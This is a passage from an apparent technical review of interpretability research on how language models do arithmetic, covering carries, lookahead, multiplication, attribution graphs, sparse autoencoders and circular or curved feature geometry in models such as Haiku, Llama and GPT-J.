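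The answers 98 and 92, which the model gave when the researchers reversed a last digit, don't rule out carrying. Both 9+9 and 6+6 need a carry, as 6+9 does, so a model that carried could also have given those answers. The better evidence against carrying is that the rough-size features hardly changed when the last-digit path failed. A sharper test would replace the "_6 + _9" features with those for 6+1. A model that carried should then answer 87, because the tens would lose the extra 1, while a model that estimates the size separately should answer 97. Baeumel and colleagues ran something close to the opposite swap in Llama, putting in units digits that need a carry, and the tens digit mostly did not change, which agrees with the account of Haiku.

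### How good is the imitation?

A replacement model's accuracy shows how much of the original network's behavior it misses, but it is only weak evidence that the two work the same way, because the replacement can reach the same outputs by another route. Ameisen and colleagues measured this accuracy on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features and no corrections. On varied text, the replacement's top choice matched the original's about half the time. They excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than one on ordinary text. The figure doesn't cover Haiku or sums.

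The corrections fill the remaining gap, but they enter the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs. The researchers can therefore see how much an error node adds to a later feature but not where that amount came from. On general text, the features fail to reproduce about 11.5% of the feed-forward outputs for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, on a normalized scale. In one example, a disguised request for malicious code, nearly everything at the disguised words was error nodes, and the graph was useless. Addition is far from that case, but its published graph was simplified by hand, and the researchers deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour such simplified graphs account for.

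They tested whether the imitation uses the same mechanism as the model, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. (This differs from faithfulness as the share of behaviour that a circuit keeps.) They made the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its corrected imitation and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. So the graphs predict fairly well which features matter to which others, but they poorly predict the size of an effect many layers later.

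Because a cross-layer feature writes to all later layers, it can replace a chain of steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the model really builds up its representation in steps, the graph hides them. GPT-J seems to build the helix for 95 over layers 14 to 18, and a cross-layer feature could make a similar process in Haiku look like a single lookup.

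The labels can also be wrong. Before looking at the grids, the researchers mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 so often followed it in the text samples. They also had trouble distinguishing rough features of different widths. On two-digit sums, the grid corrected such mistakes because it lists every case. No such list exists for most of what a language model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is among the successes they chose to present.

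### A check against a known circuit

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's internals, but they can try the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accompanied the release of a library that builds attribution graphs for these models. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

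Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a task with an existing explanation for comparison. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that some of its neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on the model, built the graph for this prompt and selected the features with the most influence on the answer. It then varied the starting year to see which answers each feature promoted.

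The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, though the picture was less tidy.

| Feature | Active for starting years | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature for the answer 18 | nearly all | years above 12, most of all those above 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| Near-lookup | 11 only | numbers around 11 |
| Opposite rule | below 27 | low numbers |
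| Parity | odd years | even numbers |

Unlike the neurons in the earlier study, the first feature hardly depends on the starting year, so it favours 62 even when the war began in 1790. The narrow features look more like entries in a table than a comparison of two numbers, and Goodfire notes that they resemble Haiku's addition features. The parity feature is also active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons", where an opposite comes next. It ranked sixth among the influences on the answer 20, although the task has nothing to do with parity.

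Goodfire's choices explain part of the untidiness. It selected features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many, and it didn't group similar features by hand as the Anthropic researchers do. For several features, the answers they promoted also didn't match the texts on which they were most active, and Goodfire couldn't explain why. Still, in the same model and on the same task, the neurons showed a general comparison where some of the sparse features showed special cases. Some of the table-like appearance of Haiku's addition may also come from the transcoder, which has to describe everything with features that are rarely active.

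## Longer numbers, other operations and other notations

Llama completes "36+59=" with a single token. Longer sums need several tokens, and the model writes the leading digits first, although carries move from right to left. The school method avoids this problem by starting at the right. Changing the last digit of one operand can change every digit of the answer, since 4,999+5,000 is 9,999 and 4,999+5,001 is 10,000. A model that writes the second answer one digit at a time has to add the units column before it can write the first 1.

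Columns whose digits add up to 9 are awkward because they pass a carry to the left only if they receive one. Columns that add up to 10 or more always pass one on, and columns that add up to 8 or less never do. In 4,999+5,001, the three columns on the left all add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on 9+1 in the units. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, which makes long chains like this rare, and a model can score well on random sums without being able to handle them.

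### Small adders that handle carries

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained 44 small transformers from scratch on addition, subtraction or both. The numbers had 5 to 15 digits, and each digit was a token. They divide the work of the addition networks into sub-tasks:

- Simple addition gives the last digit of a column's sum and ignores carries.
- Simple carry records whether a column adds up to 10 or more. Some networks compute it, but they don't need it.
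- Sum type sorts each column into "carry", "possible carry" (a sum of 9) or "no carry".
- Sum validation settles the possible carries from right to left. A possible carry becomes a real one if the column to its right carries.

The table applies them to 4,999+5,001.

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4+5 | 9+0 | 9+0 | 9+1 |
| Simple addition | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
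| Sum type | possible | possible | possible | carry |
| Sum validation | carry | carry | carry | carry |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry out of the thousands column gives the leading 1. To get each of the other answer digits, add the two digits in its column, add any carry from the right, and keep only the ones digit.

To find out where a network does this, the researchers mean-ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer at each token position. One five-digit network needed 36 of these heads and layers, counted separately at each position. It computed the sum types before producing any of the answer. All fifteen two-layer addition networks contained the same required sub-tasks. That is good evidence for a shared method, although the researchers searched for sub-tasks they had defined in advance, after two earlier guesses at the algorithm had failed.

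| Digits | Layers | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

According to Quirke and colleagues, a one-layer network can pass a carry across two digits but not three. A carry must cross three digits when a column carries and the two columns to its left both add up to 9, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. The network got 1.26% of sums wrong, so this weakness could explain nearly all of its errors.

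Quirke and colleagues added rare carry chains to the training data, so their results show what a small transformer can learn about carries. A language model, however, has to learn from whatever sums its training text contains.

Subtraction raises the same difficulty with borrowing, as in 100,000−1, and networks trained only on subtraction were less accurate than the adders. Quirke and colleagues then copied an adder's weights into a larger network and trained it on four subtractions for every addition. Most networks built this way became very accurate at both. In one of them, 42 of the 48 copied parts still served addition, 40 served subtractions with a positive answer, and 29 served those with a negative answer. Some heads that had added pairs of digits now also subtracted them, and others read the operator and the sign so that later layers could pick the right result.

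Pretrained models seem to share less between addition and subtraction. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that control single digits and found largely different sets for the two operations. Their result isn't directly comparable with the one from the small networks, because a part in those networks can be a whole feed-forward layer, with room for separate neurons for each operation.

### How far ahead pretrained models look

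An earlier paper, *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), argues that pretrained language models look only one digit ahead. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write answers digit by digit. For 147+293, the tens add up to 13, so checking the tens is enough to get the hundreds digit, 4. For 147+255, the tens add up to 9, so a model must also check the units to get 402 rather than an answer in the 300s.

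Their evidence comes partly from linear probes, which could read the coming units digit less than 24% of the time while these two models were producing the hundreds digit, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers also tested both models on 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The models had trouble with the hundreds digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether the units produced a carry (246+155) or not (256+142), and did well on the other three patterns.

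On 5,000 random sums of two three-digit numbers, the first digit was wrong this often:

| Model | Sum alone | After one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The researchers calculate that a model with one digit of lookahead should be wrong 2.6% of the time, and they take the close match as support. But this treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits, a model that uses only the tens and guesses when they add up to 9 would be wrong 5% of the time, or 4.5% if it always predicted no carry in those cases. Both models do better than that after a worked example, so they probably make some use of the units. The one-digit account is right about where the errors fall, but it seems to underestimate the models' accuracy.

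With more operands, the carry can be larger and more columns become ambiguous. When four numbers are added, the carry from the right can be as large as 3, so the hundreds digit is in doubt if the tens digits add up to 7 to 9, 17 to 19 or 27 to 29. The researchers predicted errors in 12% of first digits, and weighting the sums by how often they occur raises this to 15%. From two to eleven operands, the first-digit accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as predicted, and somewhat faster from eight operands on. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and leave open whether larger ones look further ahead.

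Llama-3-8B reads and writes up to three digits at once, so it handles the carries within 147+255 in one prediction, and probes could recover all three digits of the answer when it makes that prediction. Carries between tokens still cause errors. For 111,382+111,634, the first answer token is 223 rather than 222 because 382+634 exceeds 1,000. Llama was much less accurate on the thousands digit in sums like this one than in sums like 111,721+111,435, where the hundreds digits alone determine the carry. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama also looks one digit ahead, even though it doesn't read numbers one digit at a time.

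The accounts of Llama's arithmetic in terms of size suggest another explanation, that the model may misjudge the carry because it estimates the sum only roughly. There is a carry when the last three digits add up to at least 1,000. A rough estimate could easily put 382+634=1,016 below 1,000, but is less likely to do so for 721+435=1,156. When the hundreds digits add up to 9, the total always lies between 900 and 1,098, so both explanations generally predict errors there. They differ on a sum such as 301+600=901, which is well below 1,000 although its hundreds digits add up to 9. The researchers sorted their sums by carry pattern and not by distance from 1,000, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

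### Reading a carry and changing one

If a model computes carries as a separate step, researchers should be able to find a carry in its activations and change it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes on three-digit sums detect a carry in any column with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. But the sum itself becomes readable at the same layer, so the carry could be a by-product of the sum.

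Attempts to change a carry by editing a model's activations have mostly failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests Olmo-3-7B, an open model, while it writes out an addition column by column. It uses 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that flipping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. Swapping the part of the activation vector that distributed alignment search picked out produced exactly the expected answer in 12.5% of pairs in the finished model and 1.6% in an earlier version. Replacing the whole activations at eight tokens never produced it.

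This agrees with the digit swaps in Llama, which changed the units digit but usually produced no carry into the tens. The researchers may have searched in the wrong places or with the wrong methods. Or there may be no separate carry to change, as in the account of Haiku, where the tens digit comes from the rough size of the whole sum.

### Multiplication

Multiplication makes each digit depend on more of the input. For 36×59, the columns work out like this:

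1. Units: 6×9 = 54. Write 4 and carry 5.
2. Tens: 3×9 + 6×5 = 57, plus 5 is 62. Write 2 and carry 6.
3. Hundreds: 3×5 = 15, plus 6 is 21. Write 1 and carry 2.
4. Thousands: write 2, which gives 2,124.

In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the operands' digits, counted from the right starting at 0, the running total of column $k$ is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor \hat c_{k-1}/10\right\rfloor,$$

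and its last digit is the answer's digit. An addition column has one pair of digits, but the middle column of a four-digit multiplication has four products as well as everything carried from the right.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer, four-head transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units first, so carries ran in the order the digits were written. Networks trained in the ordinary way on questions and answers still got less than 1% of products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. A twelve-layer network did no better. The networks quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, then the third, but never the four in between.

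The same small network got all 1,000 test products right when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples include the working, so 12×34 comes with 48, 360 and the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remain and the network has to do the intermediate steps internally.

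The successful network spreads those steps over token positions. At each position, a first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores the result there. Before the network writes an answer digit, second-layer heads collect the stored results for the digit pairs it needs. For the third digit from the right, these pairs are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with those from the columns to its right. Two tests support this. In the successful network, changing an input digit moved the logits of the answer digits that depend on it, whereas in the ordinary network the logits of the middle digits did not move. A linear probe also recovered the running total $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful network than from the ordinary one.

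In Bai and colleagues' formula, each first-layer head outputs a weighted sum of one vector for each digit. A sum of separate contributions can't by itself be a product, so the later feed-forward layers presumably compute the products, although the paper describes the heads as computing them.

The successful network also places digits on circles. A constant and waves of period 10, 5 and 2, six terms in all, account for 99% of the variation across the ten digits in its final vectors and 84% in its token vectors. Six such terms would account for about 56% of the variation in ten arbitrary values, so the 99% figure is convincing and the 84% figure less so. The paper also reports a perfect fit after adding two more frequencies, but the fit then has ten terms, enough to match any ten values exactly.

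To check their diagnosis, the researchers trained a network without written intermediate steps but with an extra objective that made two of its second-layer heads supply the running total $\hat c_k$ to a linear readout. It got 99% of products right. The small network therefore had enough capacity, but ordinary training failed to find the solution. The fix works only when researchers already know the task's intermediate quantity.

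Adding positions can help too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) gave a small multiplication network a space before each answer digit. The network used the space's position to represent the incoming carry and predict the next digit. According to the paper, this is compatible with the partial rules in large pretrained models because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

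Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not need distant information. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and trained a network with 321 weights to perform one step, using only numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. The network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it many times.

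Wei's result shows that the rule is simple. It is weaker evidence about whether a language model could discover the rule, because the network started with the products and was trained on the correct next step. The network also took about as many steps as the numbers had digits, while a language model has a fixed number of layers to compute its first answer token.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its steps runs through all its layers again for each token, and later steps can read the earlier ones. For 4,999+5,001, it can write that 9+1 makes 10, carry the 1, and move left one column at a time, so each step depends on only one column and one carry. Wei considers this a partial remedy because the steps still form a single line of text. Wei says that written steps and related methods have let networks handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, but not much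 longer.

The Olmo study measured the benefit in a pretrained model, using three versions of Olmo-3-7B. The first was trained on example answers, the second was further trained on preferences between answers, and the third, the finished model, also received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version answered 384 sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once giving only the answer and once writing out the steps.

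Only the finished model gained significantly from writing out steps, by 6.2 percentage points, and its gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison counts only sums where both attempts finished. For the finished model, this left 291 of the 384, because it sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer, especially on six-digit sums. The 6.2 points therefore don't account for these failures.

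The researcher then gave each version the steps that another version had written and asked for the final answer. All three were more accurate with the finished model's steps, so the later training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than how well it reads them. But the versions may have just copied an answer that the steps already contained.

Another experiment hid parts of the written working from the model while it continued. Hiding the statement that applies a carry changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random statement. Also hiding the previous statement, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the finished model significantly more than hiding a random pair. The model evidently uses the written carry and can recover it from the line before. But hiding both statements also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing,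 so it removed more than the carry. The carry in Olmo's working comes before the answer and affects it, whereas the carry in Haiku's explanation of 36+59, given after the answer, had played no part in it.

### The same sum in words and code

Models also get different results when the same calculation appears in another notation. Naganna and colleagues posed calculations to three Llama models as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, always with an answer of one token. On 2,520 multiplications, the share of correct answers was:

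| Model | Symbols | Words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The researchers asked whether each notation uses its own neurons. For every operation and notation, they took 200 calculations that the model got right and used half of them to rank the late-layer neurons by how much patching each one changed the answer. They then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three notations. In Llama-3-8B, the three lists overlapped most when each held the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the notations share a core of neurons alongside more specialised ones.

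The shared neurons were tested on the other half of the calculations, with all other late-layer neurons held at their averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought faithfulness for addition and subtraction close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division needed more. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

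To find the cause of failures, they collected calculations that a model got right in one notation and wrong in another, up to 600 for each direction. They then copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, with lists of 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. It corrected about 90% of the divisions from words to symbols, but results for division from code to symbols were more erratic. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

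Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from the shared neurons' activations, not from the use of different neurons. The evidence supports this for the last stage, because restoring the shared neurons wouldn't have corrected so many failures if other neurons had been strongly promoting a wrong answer. But the evidence doesn't show that the shared neurons were merely too weak, because they could also have been active for the wrong numbers.

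The experiment also can't show what went wrong earlier. Many of these neurons raise the logits of particular answers, so copying their activations from a run that ended in 95 largely copies the answer 95, whatever caused the failure. The cause may lie in the attention heads that bring the operands to the last position, because the narrow copying route that Mamidanna and colleagues isolated isn't enough for words or code. Copying only the output of those heads from the successful run would test this, but Naganna and colleagues leave the heads to later work.

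## Can many small contributions be given a short explanation?

Researchers can list thousands of neurons that help Llama produce the answer 95, and switching off 28 of them is usually enough to make such an answer wrong. A list like this isn't a short explanation, but it doesn't rule one out. In the small networks that add on a circle, hundreds of neurons together approximate a single integral.

Whether a language model's addition has a short explanation depends on how many parts the explanation keeps, how long the description of each part is, and how much of the model's behaviour the description predicts. An explanation that keeps every neuron with all its weights predicts everything, but it is no shorter than the model. "The model adds the two numbers" is very short and predicts 98% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to two-digit sums. But it doesn't predict that switching off two particular neurons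 in layer 18 moves probability to the right answer's neighbours. So an explanation also has to predict what a model does after researchers change something inside it.

### Four explanations compared

| Explanation | Parts kept | Description of each part | Behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron rules in Llama-3-8B | 3,200 neurons per operation | one or more rules, such as "the sum ends in 5"; no rule for 9% of the neurons | high faithfulness, with the neurons' real activations |
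| Helix neurons in GPT-J | 4,587 neurons | 27 fitted numbers for the neuron's input | about 75% of the performance with real inputs |
| Addition module in Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons in layer 18 | a period, and directions for reading and writing | 86.4% of sums right, against 94.6% for the intact model |
| Sparse features in Anthropic's 18-layer model | 2,931 features | a 100-by-100 picture, or a label such as "_6 + _9" | no figure for sums; the same top token about half the time on varied text |

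The rows can't be ranked against each other, because they cover four models and the last column mixes different measures. Only the 75% for GPT-J comes from an experiment that put a description's predictions into the model. In both Llama experiments, the chosen neurons kept their real activations. The count of 28 neurons is also low partly because it covers only one layer.

GPT-J's row shows that whether a description is short depends on what it is compared with. With 27 numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, the description contains about 124,000 numbers. That is far fewer than the 46 million activations it summarizes, one per neuron for each of the 10,000 sums, but far more than the 10,000 entries in a table of the answers. The description leaves the neurons' writing directions, about 19 million more numbers, unchanged in the model.

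The 28 Llama neurons could be described far more briefly. If ten numbers were enough to give each neuron's period, the phases it reads and the angle at which it writes, the whole module would take 280 numbers. Feucht and colleagues tested the module by switching neurons off and reversing their signs, so their results don't show whether Llama would still add if those 280 numbers replaced the real activations.

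A short label such as "the sum ends in 5" can also make an explanation look shorter than it is, because it takes the sum as given. Nine of the 27 numbers used to describe each GPT-J neuron do the same, since they describe how the neuron's input depends on a+b. That is reasonable for neurons in late layers, which use a sum that earlier layers have computed, but an explanation made only of such neurons would leave out how the model adds.

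### The last digit, counted two ways

Finding the last digit of 36+59 is a small enough problem to list every case. A lookup table needs 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, and the entry for 6 and 9 is 5.

On the circle of period 10, the four products in the angle-addition identities also give the correct last digit of the sum for all 100 pairs of digits, even with every cosine and sine rounded to one decimal place. The rounding moves each digit by at most 1.3°, and so each sum by at most 2.6°, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart.

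| | Table of digit pairs | Products on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that compute | 100 | 4 |
| Constants | 100 answers | 20 coordinates |
| Parts active on one sum, on average | 1 | 3.2 |
| Parts for the last two digits at once | 10,000 | 4, on the circle of period 100 |

The average in the third row is below 4 because the sines of 0 and 5 are zero on this circle, so some of the products are zero. The products in the last row need more precise coordinates because rounding to one decimal place would put 1 and 2 at the same point on the larger circle. Three decimal places are enough for every pair.

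So the circle needs 25 times fewer parts than the table, but about three times as many of its parts are active on any one sum. Both counts are legitimate, but the circle is shorter by the first and the table by the second. Training a cross-layer transcoder favours the table, because it penalises active features and not inactive ones.

The transcoder can even turn a circle into a table. Each of its features takes one straight-line reading of the vector and applies a threshold. Suppose the vector holds both operands on circles of period 10, at the angles α and β, and one feature reads

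$$\cos(\alpha-216^\circ)+\cos(\beta-324^\circ).$$

This equals 2 when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it is at most 1.81 for the other 99 pairs, so a feature with a threshold of 1.9 is active only for that pair. A hundred such features, built from two circles, would form a complete lookup table even though the model itself might not have one. Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature is therefore weak evidence of a table. It isn't evidence of rotation either, because the same features would describe a real table equally well.

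Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, have the same bias. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that an autoencoder succeeds only to the extent that its built-in assumptions match how the data are organised. With a threshold, the assumption is that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. This holds for the last digits on the circle, since a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the other nine. The method therefore works, but it outputs ten separate features, with nothing to show that they form a circle.

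### Treating a circle as one unit

If cutting up a circle makes the description long, one remedy is to count the circle as a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition of when this is justified. They let a feature have several dimensions, so that it assigns a point in a small space to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift that space so that it splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, whose joint distribution has one of these forms:

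$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

In the left-hand form, the parts are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of places. In the right-hand form, $\delta(b)$ stands for inputs on which $b$ is always zero, and these inputs never overlap with the others. An example is a feature that gives each breed of dog its own axis. A feature is irreducible if no rotation produces either form.

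Real activations never fit such forms exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation, so a high score means, despite the name, that the parts are hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band around a straight line. A genuine circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The circle of last digits meets both conditions. If all ten digits are equally common, the two coordinates share at least 1.5 of the 3.3 bits in a last digit, and no straight line passes through more than two of the ten digits' positions.

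Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 for such features, starting from a trained sparse autoencoder. Two directions are enough to represent a circle, but both would have to be active at most points, and the penalty on active directions discourages that. The autoencoder should therefore learn many directions around the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways and scored 1,000 of these groups. The groups for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When the scores were combined another way, the months fell to 105th, so the ranking is fairly rough.

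They also tested whether models use the circles. In questions such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved Monday to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole vector did. When they moved the point off the circle in Mistral, the predicted day changed with the point's angle.

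This is strong evidence that the models store weekdays on a circle, but it doesn't show that they add on it. Feucht's group later found that Llama adds weekdays and months as ordinary numbers. A short description of how a model stores something therefore doesn't explain what the model computes with it.

The definition also fits the helix poorly. A number's place on the circle of period 100 fixes its place on the circle of period 10, so the two are far from independent, and the definition would tend to merge them into one four-dimensional feature. Yet the neurons in Llama's layer 18 work on one period at a time, in nearly perpendicular planes. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no intervention in the model. This matters for addition because the definition would tend to pick out different units from those the neurons use.

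### What cutting up a curve costs

Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line can be described in both ways. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. Ten sparse features represent the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with two or three active at a time. But the average vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 trace a single twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variation. Replacing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line.

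The curve is most useful for describing the computation. Haiku has to compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Described with sparse features, this comparison involves many connections between count features and width features. Described with curves, it is a rotation by an attention head that lines each count up with a slightly larger line width, so the head attends strongly to the last line break only when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

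Many parts of the model also contribute to the count, much as many neurons contribute to a sum. Five heads in the first layer each write almost along a straight line, but their total follows a curve. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A single head couldn't write the curve, since a head only passes on weighted combinations of what it reads. No head's contribution is enough alone, but one curve with one variable describes their total.

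Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of describing such a curve in pieces a "complexity tax". They still see a use for sparse features, because the features led them to the curve. Before they looked at Haiku's attribution graph, they had made little progress with patching and probes, since they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric description also takes researchers a lot of time, and it is straightforward only for quantities with a known order. Addition is a favourable case because two-digit numbers have such an order.

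### Curves that end up in many features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how often sparse autoencoders break up a curve. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Compact capture: a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, reproduces every point on it.
- Shattering: each stretch of the curve has its own features.
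- Dilution: the features overlap, and no small group covers the curve.

The first experiments used artificial vectors, each a sum of a few known shapes such as circles, helices and spheres. Every shape had a compact description by construction. The autoencoder recovered these descriptions best when it could use about four features per vector. With fewer, it broke the shapes into fragments, and with many more, it spread them across too many features.

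They then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features per token, and examined curves for ideas such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. Averaged over curves and designs, a group of features kept gaining accuracy until it was much larger than the curve's number of dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the study, calls this dilution. For calendar years, most autoencoders had features for the last digit, active every ten years, and features for the decade. This is similar to how Haiku's addition separates the last digit from the rough size.

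Labels for individual pieces can be misleading. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It lists 23 features that reconstruct the curve, with automatically generated labels such as words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the boundaries between XML tags. A reader would be unlikely to guess from these labels that the curve is about rhyme.

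If an autoencoder can spread a compact structure over many redundant features, as in the experiment with artificial shapes, then finding 2,931 addition features doesn't show that the 18-layer model adds in a complicated way. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to neurons, because they are part of the model and not products of the method of analysis.

### Always active, or active together

An activation can be spread over many features for different reasons. Some features are active on nearly every text, so they explain little about how the model adds 36+59. Others are each active on only a few inputs, and several of them add up to the activation. Counting how often two features are active together doesn't distinguish these cases, because a feature that is nearly always active will be active alongside almost any other feature.

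To separate them, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. It records only whether feature $i$ is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$), and fits

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is on, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features. No two of the ten features for "ends in 0" to "ends in 9" are ever on together, so their links would be strongly negative. Four features that held the four products would come on together for sums and stay off in other text, so their links would be positive. A feature that is on almost everywhere would have a large $h$ and links near zero.

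The choice of text matters because, in a data set that contains only sums, the four products are nearly always on and look like features without specific content. The answer then depends on the sizes of their activations, which this model leaves out.

A quantity can also be in constant use because it is always relevant. Haiku's character count matters at every token, so the six dimensions that hold it are always in use. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage for their ablation experiment, because other features are less likely to share those dimensions.

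Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to find features that belong together, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups well, and so did a simpler measure of how often one feature is on when another is. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed. This may be one reason their earlier search found so few clear circles, and they had themselves suspected their clustering. But the test covered only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround. Goodfire has since described block-sparse featurizers, which count a whole block of directions as one active unit. A circle then adds no more to the count than a single direction does, so there is less pressure in training to split it up.

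### Fewer parts without learned features

The parts of the explanation could also be the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a circuit-tracing method on neurons alone. An explanation in neurons needs no auxiliary network and has no error nodes, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. But their results on subject-verb agreement don't show how much a circuit for addition would shrink. The explanation would also have to describe how the neurons work together, since Llama's neurons for period 5 make sense only as a group of arrows that add up.

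A more radical approach is to train a model that is simple from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanism. It therefore describes transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits are much simpler, but sparser weights make the models less capable. This suggests that some of the complexity in ordinary models is useful, though it may only mean that sparse models are harder to train.

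A small circuit can perform well and still misrepresent how the model works. The LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results on sparse weights, then gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method produced unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. Likewise, someone could search for the 28 neurons in layer 18 that keep the most sums right, and keep more than 86% right, without learning more about how Llama adds.

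### What the short descriptions leave over

Every short description so far of how language models add leaves something out: the neurons without a rule in Llama-3-8B, about a quarter of GPT-J's performance, and 8 points of accuracy in Llama's layer 18. These gaps could mean that part of the computation has no description shorter than a list of its individual contributions.

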